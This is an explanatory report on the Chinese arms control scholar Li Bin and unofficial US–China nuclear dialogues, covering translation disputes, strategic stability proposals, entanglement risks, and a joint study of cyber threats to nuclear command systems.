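# Li Bin's Role in Unofficial US–China Talks on Nuclear Risk and Emerging Technology

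## Li Bin and how the unofficial nuclear talks work

Li Bin is a Chinese physicist and a professor of international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He writes about nuclear weapons and arms control, and since at least 2006 he has joined unofficial meetings where Chinese and American specialists discuss both. These meetings matter because the two governments have hardly talked about nuclear weapons officially. In *Taking Stock*, a review of the unofficial talks by participants, Roberts (2020) writes that the two countries' presidents agreed in 1997 and again in 2006 to start an official nuclear dialogue, but neither agreement produced a lasting one. The two defence ministries held a single experts' seminar at the Pentagon in April 2008. A US arms sale to Taiwan later that year ended plans for a second.

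Li studied physics at Peking University and took his doctorate at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear warheads. He directed the arms control division at the academy's Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics and held a fellowship at MIT and Princeton. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, lists him as a former senior fellow, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) lists him as a non-resident fellow. In 2021 he and a group of Chinese and American colleagues published a paper on cyber threats to nuclear command systems.

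### Tracks and terms

Organisers classify these meetings by who attends. Track 1 talks are between governments, while Track 2 talks are among academics and other non-officials. In Track 1.5, officials and serving officers join the outside experts but attend in a private capacity. Santoro and Gromoll (2020) use the terms this way in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, but acknowledge that not everyone does. David Santoro helped run a long Track 1.5 series for Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, and Robert Gromoll attended from the State Department.

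Participants speak in a "private capacity", a convention whose limits everyone present knows. Organisers opened each round by asking participants not to quote one another by name. American officials repeated the private-capacity disclaimer before giving their papers, but the State and Defense departments still had a say beforehand in the timing and the messages. The convention lets participants suggest ideas that a government can later disown.

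Most of the arguments are about retaliation. A country that can survive a nuclear attack and still strike back has a second-strike capability. When two countries both have this capability and neither can protect itself from the other's retaliation, they are in mutual vulnerability. China has a declared policy of no first use, which means it promises never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. For decades it also kept a small force, based on the theory of minimum deterrence, which holds that a country needs only enough weapons to retaliate with damage an attacker would find unacceptable.

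China plans to ride out a nuclear attack and retaliate with whatever missiles survive. American missile defence alarms Chinese experts, even when Washington says it is aimed at North Korea, because a modest system that couldn't stop a full Russian salvo might well stop a handful of missiles. Chinese delegates therefore kept asking the United States to accept mutual vulnerability in public. The Americans replied that it was already an "objective fact", but that no president could say so to Congress or to allies who rely on US nuclear protection.

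Li and the Americans use "strategic stability" to mean a condition in which neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to enter an arms race. Many of Li's Chinese colleagues used it to mean the health of the whole relationship. Participants also often refer to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack, support decisions and carry orders to the forces. Entanglement, another common term, means that nuclear and conventional forces share systems, sites or weapon types, so that an attack on one may look like an attack on the other. Roberts recalls that when American participants objected to China basing nuclear and conventional missiles together, the Chinese replied that the objection only confirmed that doing so was wise.

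The two sides also disagreed about confidence-building measures, such as launch notifications or hotlines, which are meant to reduce the fear of hostile intent. The Americans expected small practical steps to build trust from the bottom up. The Chinese thought trust had to begin with the leaders. They could point to the exchange visits between their weapons scientists and US laboratories in the 1990s, which ended in accusations of spying from a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox.

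### The 2011 argument about expertise

In October 2011 Li addressed a complaint then common in Washington that the Second Artillery kept avoiding the regular high-level talks the Pentagon wanted. The Second Artillery, later renamed the Rocket Force, was the Chinese missile force responsible for land-based nuclear weapons. Many Americans assumed that its officers feared the talks would bring pressure and demands for more openness.

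In *Promoting Effective China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dialogue*, Li (2011) reasoned that expertise, and the habits and confidence that come with it, explained why China's nuclear weapons scientists talked with foreigners and the Second Artillery didn't. The scientists guard equally sensitive secrets, he wrote, and foreigners had pressed them just as hard to talk. Yet they would go to almost any meeting, bilateral or multilateral, friendly or not. If secrecy and pressure were the same for both institutions, neither could explain the difference.

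He then described how the scientists had acquired theirs. From the late 1980s the weapons institutes sent people to international scientific meetings, where at first they were willing to discuss only technical matters, such as the consequences of nuclear war or how to verify reductions. They could argue with graphs and formulas, as they did at home. After they had made friends there, they began to talk about policy too. Scientists from Italy and the United States helped the institutes apply for foreign foundation money and hold meetings of their own. The institutes sent young staff to train at Princeton, MIT, Stanford, the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories. After the Cox report stopped the official laboratory exchange in 1999, Chinese weapons scientists kept meeting their American counterparts elsewhere.

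The Second Artillery started later and with less experience. Its first observers at Track 1.5 meetings were mostly foreign-affairs officials. It then sent professors who taught strategy at its own colleges. They began in the back row and later moved to the table, where they were allowed to speak, while younger officers took the seats behind them. Before each meeting, the officers also had to meet with other Chinese agencies to compare positions, which Li considered training in itself.

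Other records support much of this. CSIS's *China - U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dynamic* (2006) lists both Li and Senior Colonel Yang Chengjun of Second Artillery headquarters as participants in a June 2006 meeting in Beijing. Yang attended earlier than Santoro and Gromoll's account would suggest, since they say the force joined the talks only in the late 2000s. In 2007 Yang published the newspaper article that Li cites as a sign of growing confidence, in which he called for more openness about nuclear strategy. Pacific Forum's summary of the November 2011 meeting describes a Second Artillery major general as "very interactive throughout". Pacific Forum (2013) lists two professors from the Second Artillery's command college as full participants in the January 2013 meeting, much as Li had described.

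China's missile force did come to take part in Track 1.5 talks, but it is harder to say whether expertise was the cause. Li compared scientists with missile officers, and the two groups differed in more ways than he allowed for. A physicist can begin with seismology or radiation, but a missile officer's special knowledge is of deployments and readiness, which are sensitive from the start. The scientists owed their careers to foreign training, while the officers answered to a chain of command. The scientists were also invited to scientific conferences, whereas the Second Artillery was asked to hold formal talks with the Pentagon. Talking may also have produced the expertise, since an institution that has permission to talk will learn by doing so.

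Gregory Kulacki, then China project manager at the Union of Concerned Scientists, gave a different explanation when he and Li spoke in Washington that month. According to the Carnegie Endowment's record of the event, *Making the U.S.-Chinese Nuclear Dialogue Effective* (2011), he blamed mismatched vocabularies and mistrust, which more experts alone would not resolve.

Li had expected growing expertise to prepare the ground for high-level military talks "in the near future". By the mid-2010s China had many more capable specialists, and Roberts reports that they were apparently unanimous in advising the Communist Party's leaders to accept an American invitation to official talks on strategic stability. The leaders refused. One reason Santoro and Gromoll heard from the Chinese side was that China expected to be pressed for transparency, the explanation Li had rejected. Growing expertise probably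 helped decide who spoke at unofficial meetings, but it wasn't enough to bring about official talks.

Li made three recommendations based on his comparison. American universities and non-governmental organisations should invite young Second Artillery officers as visiting scholars, and the US government should help with their visas. The Pentagon should invite the Chinese military to write a joint glossary of nuclear terms, like the one American and Chinese scientists had finished in 2008. The US government should also say publicly that it valued the Track 1.5 talks, and keep supporting them.

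### The Beijing and Hawaii dialogues

Li was referring mainly to two linked series of Track 1.5 talks, one held in Beijing and the other in Hawaii. Roberts counts 22 meetings between 2004 and 2019, half in each place, though CSIS's *Conference on U.S.-China Strategic Nuclear Dynamics* (2006) traces the Beijing series to a meeting in January 2000. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US Defense Department, spent about $5 million on these 22 meetings. Several American institutes took turns organising the talks, and the main Chinese host was the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies, a think tank with ties to the military. The Beijing sessions grew from 29 people in 2004 to more than 80 after 2009.

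Roberts, who attended most of the meetings and spent four years in between as a Pentagon official, divides the talks into three phases. In the first, each side explained its policies and worked out what the other meant by its terms. In the second, the Chinese began to disagree with one another in front of the Americans. In 2008 the Americans learned of a high-level review in Beijing of whether to keep no first use at all. Party leaders had decided to address the weakness of their small force by improving its quality first, because a large build-up would fit poorly with China's "peaceful rise". More worryingly, discussions of a war over Taiwan showed that each side expected the other to face the decision to escalate. In the last phase, the meetings became repetitive and grievances accumulated.

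Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, describes the same three phases in her chapter of *Taking Stock*, but she dates the decline from 2017, with the Trump administration. Roberts saw the limits of the process by 2009. The choice of date implies a view of who was to blame, and participants in the September 2020 workshop that led to the book did not settle that question.

The facts of the ending are less disputed. The Chinese hosts put off the 2018 Beijing round, citing new US sanctions on the military's equipment department and its chief. No Rocket Force officers came to Hawaii in 2019. The US agency gave the Chinese side until March 2020 to reschedule a Beijing meeting, then closed both series when no date came. Yao lists the reasons the Americans gave:

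- The Chinese organiser had not responded adequately to repeated calls for a new Beijing round.
- China's growing and opaque arsenal now required official talks.
- The unofficial talks had failed to bring official ones about.
- The Chinese were sending less senior people.

Roberts also gives a bargaining reason. Washington had warned for years that it would not accept Track 1.5 as a permanent substitute for Track 1, and officials felt they had to carry out the threat. Six years earlier, Wheeler (2014) had concluded in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, that the talks were worth continuing as long as nobody expected too much of them.

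In his chapter in the same volume, Li instead attributes the difficulties to problems getting US visas, sanctions on organisations that usually took part, and harassment of individual participants at the US border. He had already asked for help with visas in 2011. Yao reports similar problems, including trouble at airports. These complaints partly explain the small Chinese delegations in Hawaii. They explain less about Beijing, where the Americans would have done the travelling, though sanctions on the Chinese military could have made a meeting there hard to approve.

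Li wanted the talks to resume on several tracks at once. Official meetings could deal with policy, Track 2 could be used for brainstorming, and Track 1.5 could draw on both by bringing in diplomats, the militaries and the weapons laboratories. Governments would first have to give some political assurance that taking part was legal and useful. He proposed aiming for "asymmetrical strategic stability", a bargain that does not require equal arsenals. As an example of the harm done by not talking, he cited the Trump administration's invitation to China to join US–Russian negotiations on the New START treaty. Li argued that the treaty's rules for counting weapons could not fit China's force and that the American specialists had no agreed alternative. An unofficial discussion could have exposed the problem before the invitation led to a public quarrel.

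Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, thinks it would be almost pointless to revive the unofficial talks unless both sides aim to move to official ones soon. Chinese experts at the 2020 workshop said nearly the opposite, that American insistence on official (Track 1) talks had deprived both countries of a channel that worked. They have a point about the loss, since by 2020 ending the Track 1.5 talks had not led to Track 1 talks.

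Li's attendance is documented for a few of these meetings. Besides the June 2006 meeting, he took part in Beijing in February 2015, according to Pacific Forum's *The Ninth China-US Dialogue on Strategic Nuclear Dynamics* (2015), and again in August 2017. The 2017 agenda, published by Pacific Forum (2018), lists him as the Chinese speaker on world strategic stability and Roberts as the American one. He also joined the virtual workshop of September 2020. He is not on the participant lists for Beijing in January 2013 or for a Washington session in March 2017, which Pacific Forum's *In Search of Organizing Principle* (2017) covers. Pacific Forum's *The Tenth China-US Dialogue on Strategic Nuclear Dynamics* (2016) omits the Chinese delegation, so it doesn't show whether he attended the June 2016 meeting in Beijing. Because of the ban on quoting people by name, the 2017 agenda shows only that Li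 had a speaking slot, not what he said.

### The test-ban negotiations

Li's favourite evidence that such talks can matter is the negotiation of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. The negotiation predates both series of talks. In 2011 he cited it as a case where US–Chinese exchanges had proved important. In 2020 he went further and wrote that preparation of the treaty had "significantly benefited" from contacts between experts on Track 1 and Track 2. He said the same of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

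According to the Carnegie Endowment, Li joined the Chinese delegation to the test-ban negotiations in 1996, their final year. That gave him some inside knowledge, but also a stake in how the negotiations are described. Neither text names a proposal that went from an unofficial meeting into the negotiations. Li counts official and unofficial contacts together, so it is hard to tell how much credit he gives to Track 2.

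The chronology modestly supports him. Yao dates the arms control dialogue between Chinese scientists and the US National Academies to 1988, well before the treaty talks began in 1994. The laboratory exchanges ran only from 1996 to 1998, when the treaty text was nearly or already finished. So a channel existed through which expert advice could have reached the negotiators, but the dates don't show that it did.

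### Nuclear dialogues since 2024

The pandemic reduced contact to a few virtual meetings. Face-to-face Track 2 talks on nuclear strategy resumed in Shanghai in March 2024. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, attended and left worried that points he had thought settled were in doubt again. He described his concerns in an article that Thomas published in English as *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*. One well-known American scholar now said that the United States could accept a Chinese second strike of a few warheads, but not one of dozens or hundreds. Liu thought this suggested that Washington might want to keep the option of striking first, or of threatening to.

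In July 2025 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences and a Harvard project met the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences for another Track 2 dialogue. Peach (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction*, puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads, with 1,000 expected by 2030. Chinese participants said the current force was now seen in China as too small even for minimum deterrence, which was very different from what their predecessors had told the Americans in 2008. The dialogue produced practical suggestions, such as that the two countries notify each other of missile launches and discuss how to manage incidents at sea and in space. The American delegation briefed State Department officials after returning.

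The Grandview Institution, a Chinese think tank, and the British mediation group Inter Mediate held the third dialogue in a series in Beijing on December 16–17, 2025. Topics included nuclear deterrence, crisis prevention and the effect of artificial intelligence on nuclear security, which is also a subject of the separate Brookings–Tsinghua talks. The American participants included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to the Hong Kong foundation that supported the meeting (CUSEF, 2025). The Chinese experts included Sun Xiangli of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, who had been on the Beijing list with Li in 2006. Li's name does not appear in the published accounts of these three meetings.

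## Shared terms and a shared aim for the talks

The Chinese word *weishe* was Li's best example of how translation could mislead participants in these talks. Li wrote in 2011 that China's nuclear weapons scientists use it to mean "deterrence", but the People's Liberation Army (PLA) uses it to mean "coercion". The scientists had taken their vocabulary from Western writing and United Nations documents, while the Second Artillery and most of the PLA kept to native Chinese terms.

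Suppose an American official tells a meeting in Beijing that the United States intends to strengthen deterrence in the western Pacific, and the interpreter translates "deterrence" as *weishe*. A physicist from a weapons institute hears a warning that the United States will retaliate if China attacks, while a missile officer hears a plan to use American weapons to coerce China. If the American then asks whether China's nuclear weapons are for *weishe*, the physicist can truthfully say yes and the officer can truthfully say no, since China threatens nobody. The American might conclude that the two men disagree about policy, when both have described the same plan to retaliate after an attack.

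Something like this may have happened in the first few Beijing and Hawaii meetings. Roberts recalls that the Chinese experts denied that deterrence was the core purpose of their strategy and preferred to call it counter-deterrence. They meant that an enemy who expects retaliation can't credibly use nuclear threats to bully China. Many Americans would call that deterrence. But translation doesn't explain all of the disagreement. The Chinese experts also denied that the two countries were in a deterrence relationship at all, because in their view China's strategy had developed by its own logic and not in response to anyone else's.

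### The 2008 glossary and its successor

Scientists from the two countries had by then written a shared glossary of nuclear security terms. A committee of the US National Academies and the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control decided in April 2006 that the project was feasible. The Chinese side prepared a first list of terms. The two teams then worked mainly by email, met in September 2006 and March 2007, and agreed on the final text in November 2007. The National Academies' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* came out in April 2008 with about 1,000 terms.

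The drafters paired most of these English terms with a Chinese equivalent. Where a term had one meaning in one language but several possible counterparts in the other, they agreed on a definition and printed it in both. Where speakers of the same language used a term differently, the drafters described the competing uses. The National Academies had planned to define only about 100 terms, so most of the work was translation.

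Some of the definitions are helpful. "Assassin's mace", which sounds alarming in English, is a metaphor from classical Chinese novels for a special skill used at a critical moment. The drafters also explained that American officials used "dissuasion" to mean persuading other powers not to start a military competition, whereas the French word essentially means deterrence.

The drafters were less thorough about *weishe*. They paired it with "deterrence", which they defined as preventing an action through fear of the consequences. For "compellence", the use of threats to make an adversary do something, they chose another word, *weibi*. This is sensible for anyone who adopts it. But the entry for deterrence doesn't mention that Chinese officers use *weishe* to mean coercion, although the drafters said in the preface that they would record differences between, for example, military and diplomatic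 usage.

The drafters' affiliations suggest why. All ten Chinese drafters came from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, its Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics, or the Scientists Group. A senior researcher from the PLA's armaments department supervised the Chinese review, but no reviewer is listed as coming from the Second Artillery. The drafters also preferred definitions from international documents, which favoured the scientists' vocabulary over the officers'.

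Li neither drafted nor reviewed the glossary, although he had once worked at the institute that supplied half of the Chinese drafters. His contribution came afterwards, in 2011, when he wrote that the glossary gave the translations weapons scientists used and that the Second Artillery did not fully accept it. He therefore wanted the Pentagon and the PLA to write a glossary of their own. The proposal fits his wider argument about expertise, since officers would have had to study the foreign terms to argue about them.

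Five governments produced the next joint glossary. The United States, Russia, China, France and Britain, the countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, delivered a *Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* to the treaty's review conference in 2015. The National Academies state that the US–Chinese project "led to" it. They are crediting their own work and do not describe how the idea reached the governments, but the claim is plausible. It is also much more specific than Li's claims for the test-ban talks, because it links one unofficial document to one official one.

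The 2015 glossary gave the five governments an official common text, which scientists could not have agreed to on their behalf, but it did not settle what Washington and Beijing meant by strategic stability. Some Chinese experts blamed the lack of official talks on the Obama administration, saying it had never defined the term precisely. In *Enhancing US-China Strategic Stability in an Era of Strategic Competition* (Kim, 2021), a US Institute of Peace collection of essays by six American and six Chinese specialists, Li acknowledged that strategists in both countries still did not subscribe to the traditional definition. A text agreed between governments also could not by itself change how missile officers used *weishe*. The separate talks on artificial intelligence nevertheless adopted the same method and produced their own glossary in 2024.

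Roberts, who also wrote for Kim's volume, thinks people exaggerate the quarrel over definitions. Specialists on both sides understand crisis stability, in which neither country has a reason to use nuclear weapons first, and arms race stability, in which neither has a reason to start building more. In his view, they disagree about which country is undermining stability. The Chinese say that American missile defences and long-range conventional weapons have undermined it and that China's responses have preserved it. The Americans say the relationship was stable until China began to change its forces. Shared definitions cannot resolve that dispute, and by 2020 Li was working on the separate question of what the talks should try to achieve.

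### Asymmetrical strategic stability

In his chapter of the 2020 volume that Roberts edited, Li proposed that the aim should be "asymmetrical strategic stability", with stability understood in the traditional sense. It is asymmetrical because the United States would promise to leave China's ability to retaliate intact, while China would promise not to pursue "quantitative nuclear parity".

The word "quantitative" matters because Chinese participants had told the Americans that the PLA's official dictionary defines parity as mutual vulnerability, whatever the numbers on each side. If China promised to forgo parity in that sense, it would be giving up its ability to retaliate, which Li wanted Washington to leave alone.

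Li also wanted to give transparency less priority, arguing that it is only a tool for reaching stability. American delegations had pressed for years for information about the size and purpose of China's arsenal, often as though openness were the goal. Li thought the two sides should first agree on what they want to prevent, and then ask which facts each needs from the other.

He thought such unequal forces could be stable because he considered strategic stability "not very sensitive to numbers". In 2020 he supported this view by arguing that more than half of the Cold War arms race was a contest for world leadership, and that the superpowers would have worried much less about matching each other if they had cared only about security. He offered no evidence that the share was more than half.

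His essay in Kim's volume has a better argument. China first deployed long-range missiles at fixed sites in the 1980s, which became less useful as a deterrent as their locations gradually became known. It then developed mobile missiles and submarines. An attacker has to find a mobile missile before destroying it, so the number that survive depends on how well the United States can search rather than on how many warheads it has.

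Hypothetically, if China had 100 mobile missiles with one warhead each and the United States could find and destroy 90 of them in a first strike, ten would survive. Doubling the American arsenal would not change that, because the United States would already have enough warheads for every missile it could find. Better tracking that found 95 would cut the survivors to five, and a defence able to stop five warheads would then leave China unable to retaliate. This is why Li worried about modest missile defences, space-based radars and image recognition by artificial intelligence, but not about the size of the American stockpile.

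The same reasoning shows that the size of China's own force does matter. If China built 200 mobile missiles and the United States still found nine out of ten, 20 would survive instead of ten. Li said that the surviving force is proportional to China's total of long-range mobile weapons. But he thought building more was an inefficient answer to missile defence, because technical means of getting warheads past the interceptors were cheaper and more useful. His claim still holds for American numbers and for the comparison between the two arsenals.

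Li does not use the word "asymmetrical" in the 2021 essay, but he keeps the bargain and asks more of both sides. The United States would now acknowledge China's nuclear deterrent and restrain its efforts at damage limitation, meaning measures to reduce the harm that Chinese retaliation could do. China would again promise not to seek quantitative parity, and would also restrain the growth of its arsenal. This last commitment is a significant addition because, under the 2020 version, China could have expanded a great deal without breaking its word, provided it didn't aim to match the United States.

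### The dispute over mutual vulnerability

The Chinese participants at the September 2020 workshop supported an asymmetric version of stability. Yao went further, listing the view that both countries "have to accept a certain degree of mutual vulnerability" as a product of the talks. Any consensus on this was limited to the participants. In the same volume, Roberts writes that the US government had still not answered China's question of whether it accepted mutual vulnerability as the basis of the relationship.

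American officials were reluctant to make such a statement for reasons beyond the difficulty of explaining it to Congress. Some feared that Communist Party leaders, unlike the military experts who attended the talks, would read it as appeasement and might act aggressively in a crisis, assuming the United States would be too frightened to respond. Another concern was the effect on allies such as Japan. As Li summarised the argument, China may feel freer to use conventional force against Japan if Washington announces that nuclear war with China is unthinkable. He also noted that some American experts rejected the whole idea because they believed damage limitation against China was achievable.

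The Chinese had understandable reasons for finding unspoken acceptance inadequate. American officials said for years that missile defence was not aimed at China, but Congress then removed the word "limited" from the law describing the system's purpose. In 2019 President Trump set the goal of destroying any missile launched at the United States "anywhere, anytime, anyplace". Chinese experts took this as the end of an assurance that successive presidents had given them. For a promise like the one Li proposed to work, the Chinese would have had to trust it despite that record.

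The Americans had their own doubts about what China would promise in return. Beijing does not publish the size of its arsenal, so outsiders can't check a pledge about numbers. This is a weakness in Li's treatment of transparency, because his bargain can't work without it, even if he is right that it is only a tool. The Chinese experts who gave assurances at the talks also did not decide policy, and by 2020 Roberts doubted that the leaders' earlier preference for quality over quantity still guided China's force planning. He pointed to President Xi's promises in 2016 and 2017 of a great rise in strategic capabilities, and to signs of a move towards launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack and before it lands.

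Kim, writing as an American, came fairly close to Li's position. She suggested that the two governments look for methods of arms control based on "implicit mutual vulnerability and not quantitative parity". Her suggestion differs from Li's 2021 proposal mainly in that Li wanted the United States to acknowledge China's deterrent, while Kim would have let both governments proceed as if it already had.

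### Warhead numbers and parity

Li said in 2020 that China "does not have a plan to develop nuclear parity with the United States". The following year he wrote that China was very unlikely to reach the American level in the foreseeable future. This view was not controversial at the time. Roberts also thought China's leaders appeared to have no ambition to match the United States in numbers.

In Kim's volume, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University cites estimates of about 300 Chinese warheads and 3,800 American ones, deployed and stored, a ratio of roughly one to thirteen. Kim reported a projection that China would at least double its total within a decade, and it did so in about half that time. Peach's 2026 figure of about 600 Chinese warheads is roughly a sixth of the earlier American total, and the 1,000 expected by 2030 would be about a quarter. The gap looks smaller against the roughly 1,600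 American warheads that Kim counted as deployed on long-range missiles and at bomber bases, but that comparison includes China's whole arsenal and only part of the American one.

On these figures, China's nuclear arsenal has grown quickly but is still far from parity. Li's prediction has held up so far. His statement about plans is harder to test from warhead counts, because a country would pass through 600 and 1,000 warheads whether its leaders intended to stop there or continue to 3,800.

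The growth fits much less well with the restraint on numbers that Li added in 2021. China broke no promise, since Li was proposing a bargain and the United States had not accepted its half. But Chinese leaders evidently either disagreed with him that more warheads were an inefficient way to counter missile defence or had other reasons for wanting them.

China could keep Li's promise about parity and still have far more weapons than some Americans would accept. Roberts wrote in 2020 that China was becoming a "quasi-peer", with a force much smaller than the American one but able to survive an attack and retaliate on a large scale. He cited a Pentagon estimate that Chinese land-based missiles would be able to deliver about 200 warheads to the United States by 2025, compared with about 20 in 1990. The American scholar who worried Liu Chong in 2024 would not accept retaliation by even dozens of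 Chinese warheads.

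## Cyber operations, dual-use weapons and nuclear command

Li's proposed bargain dealt with deliberate attacks and arms races, but he and his colleagues also worked on the danger that a conventional war could turn nuclear because one side misunderstood what the other had attacked. Americans had done almost all the writing on this problem until *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017) brought in Russian and Chinese specialists. James Acton, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear programme, edited the book, and Li wrote the Chinese chapter with Tong Zhao, a Carnegie fellow in Beijing. Li is listed in the Carnegie Endowment's notice for a launch in Washington that November, *Non-nuclear Weapons and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2017).

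Zhao and Li read the open Chinese literature, interviewed experts in Beijing in 2016 and held a closed roundtable with people from the military, the defence industry, think tanks and universities. Much of their chapter therefore reports the views of other Chinese experts, with whom they often disagreed.

### Strikes on shared systems

American early-warning satellites would warn Washington of a nuclear attack on the United States, and they also alert regional missile defences to conventional missiles earlier than ground radars can. Some Chinese experts have argued that in a war over Taiwan, China should destroy these satellites so that its conventional missiles can get past the defences. Zhao and Li thought officials in Washington might mistake this for preparation for a nuclear attack and might strike China's nuclear forces first.

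Most of the experts Zhao and Li interviewed weren't worried. China has far too few warheads to disarm the United States, so the experts expected Americans to understand that the strike had a local purpose. Zhao and Li replied that Washington might instead suspect a nuclear strike meant to frighten it. Losing the satellites would also make false alarms harder to correct. In 1995 Russian radars picked up a Norwegian research rocket that looked like an American submarine-launched missile, and many analysts believe working satellites helped the Russians see their mistake.

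Radars create the same problem. *Reducing the Risks of Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Zhao and Li, 2018) points out that Russia's early-warning radars also track objects in space, so American forces might attack them to protect US satellites. Moscow could see this as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. The United States and China disagree about the purpose of the radar in THAAD, the missile defence system that the United States put in South Korea. Washington said the system was there to stop North Korean missiles. Chinese experts think its radar could watch Chinese long-range missiles release their warheads and decoys, and pass the data to US homeland defences. Yin Zhuo, a retired Chinese general, argued that China should consider hitting THAAD as its first move in a war. Beijing would see such a strike as removing a threat to its ability to retaliate, while Washington would probably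 see it as an extreme provocation.

American forces could make the opposite mistake with missiles. China's DF-21 reportedly has nuclear and conventional variants, and a single version of the DF-26 can carry either warhead. A strike on what looked like a conventional missile unit might destroy nuclear weapons and lead Chinese leaders to believe that a campaign to disarm them had begun. Some foreign analysts suspect that China mixes its forces on purpose, to make the Americans afraid of hitting the conventional ones. Zhao and Li found no hard evidence of this and attributed the mixing to engineering and logistical convenience, though an American commander choosing targets would face the same problem either way. They conceded that China was finding the protection useful and had become reluctant to give it up, which fits the answer Roberts remembers getting from Chinese participants.

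The United States might also escalate without misreading China. Its nuclear strategy includes damage limitation, which requires good satellites and communications to find mobile missiles. If China destroyed some of these satellites or communications systems in a conventional war, Acton and colleagues argue, American officials might fear losing their only chance to limit the damage if the war later turned nuclear, which would give them a reason to act at once.

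Zhao and Li judged that the danger was growing but was "somewhat less serious than many foreign experts believe". They based this judgment on China's no-first-use policy and on a command system in which top leaders decide as a group and officers avoid bold action without orders. But they acknowledged that the policy calms a crisis only if Americans believe in it, and that many don't. If China dispersed its mobile missiles purely to protect them, Washington could still read the move as preparation to fire.

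### Hypersonic weapons and the early recommendations

Hypersonic weapons can manoeuvre in flight. If the United States launched one across the Pacific, China would not know at first whether it was heading for North Korea, eastern Russia or China, or whether it carried a nuclear warhead. Even once it was clearly heading for China, its target could be a command post or a nuclear missile launcher. Zhao and Li found that Chinese experts had paid little attention to these ambiguities. The experts already assumed that the United States wanted hypersonic weapons to attack China's nuclear forces, which made them more likely to assume the worst about an unclear launch.

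Zhao and Li proposed that Washington tell Chinese leaders it accepted mutual vulnerability as a fact and would plan its forces accordingly. In exchange, China would explain whether its future hypersonic weapons would carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and which satellites it would consider legitimate targets. A year later, Acton and colleagues put the idea more cautiously, as questions for Track 2 talks. They asked whether each country would disclose more about its hypersonic plans, and whether the two could jointly recognise the risks of non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

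Because relations were so poor, their main advice was for each government to start on its own. Each should teach the leaders who would make decisions in a crisis how easily either side could misread the other, and weigh that risk when buying weapons and writing war plans. Acton's closing chapter in the 2017 book identifies another obstacle, that neither side had much reason to change while it blamed the other. Chinese experts blamed the American policy of launching under attack, while some US officials blamed China's choice to run both kinds of forces through the same systems.

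### The 2021 paper on cyber operations

Zhao and Li had already discussed cyber operations in the 2017 chapter. They reasoned that the US military would have to probe an enemy's NC3 constantly in peacetime to be able to disable it, and that the enemy would sometimes notice. In 2017 the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies began a joint project on this problem. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021) presented the results in April 2021. Its four Chinese authors were Li, Lu Chuanying, Xu Manshu and Yang Fan, and the three on the Carnegie side were George Perkovich, Ariel Levite and Lyu Jinghua. All seven signed the whole text, so none of its arguments can safely be credited to Li alone.

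The group first confirmed that both governments would welcome the research, although neither promised to endorse it. It held six in-person meetings between March 2017 and November 2019, four of them in Beijing, and more than ten online seminars. Its advisers included a former deputy commander of US Cyber Command, professors from the PLA's National Defense University and researchers from the China Academy of Engineering Physics. The two teams translated the final English draft into Chinese and checked it word by word, a sensible precaution after the trouble over *weishe*.

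The members used only public sources, so that officials could discuss the text without revealing secrets. This also limited what they could find out. They admitted that they did not know the details of either country's ability to attack or defend NC3, and their scenarios are reasoned possibilities rather than findings about actual weaknesses. They considered four types:

- One country spies inside the core of the other's NC3.
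- It spies in a dual-use system connected to NC3, perhaps without knowing about the connection.
- It attacks a dual-use system to gain an advantage in a conventional war, with no wish to affect nuclear forces.
- A government that already fears for its NC3 mistakes a malfunction or human error for a cyber attack.

Perkovich and colleagues thought any of these could have four kinds of consequences. The worst is nuclear war, if a country launches because it expects to lose the ability to launch. A disabled system could also lead to accidental or unauthorised use if, for example, leaders could not take back launch authority they had delegated. A crisis could escalate without nuclear use. In the longer term, both countries might build more weapons or loosen their controls to make up for lost confidence in NC3.

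Suppose the US and Chinese navies are in a standoff near Taiwan. Months earlier, American intelligence had entered a Chinese network that carries radar warnings to both conventional and nuclear missile units, seeking reassurance that China was not preparing a nuclear attack. Chinese technicians now discover the intrusion. They can't tell whether the intruder is only reading the data or is ready to corrupt it, because the same access allows both. They may not be sure the intruder is American. Their leaders need answers within hours, though even a long investigation might not provide them.

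The leaders disconnect the network and move mobile missiles out of their bases because this seems the cautious course. American satellites detect the missiles leaving. The Americans have just lost the source that might have shown them the move was defensive, so they raise the alert level of their own forces. Both governments have tried only to protect themselves, but each now looks more dangerous to the other.

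Chinese operators might also underestimate how alarming their spying would look in Washington, because Chinese participants assumed Americans understood that China had no intention of neutralising the US arsenal.

Some of the experts Zhao and Li interviewed doubted that cyber operations were so dangerous. They said that states rarely answer cyber attacks with military force and that the predictions of escalation rested on logic rather than evidence. That is also a fair criticism of the 2021 scenarios. But ordinary cyber attacks do not threaten a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike, so past restraint is a weak guide to how leaders would respond to one that did.

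### Oversight and restraint

The group's first proposal did not need an agreement between the two countries. Each government would check its cyber operations at five levels:

- **Policy:** a national authority considers how people at home and abroad would react if they discovered the operation.
- **Technical:** specialists assess whether the tool might have unintended effects, and whether someone could turn it against their own country.
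- **Operational:** commanders make sure that an authorised chain of command stays in control.
- **Intelligence:** agencies weigh the sources and future information they would lose through exposure.
- **Legal:** lawyers review both the tool and the operation under domestic and international law.

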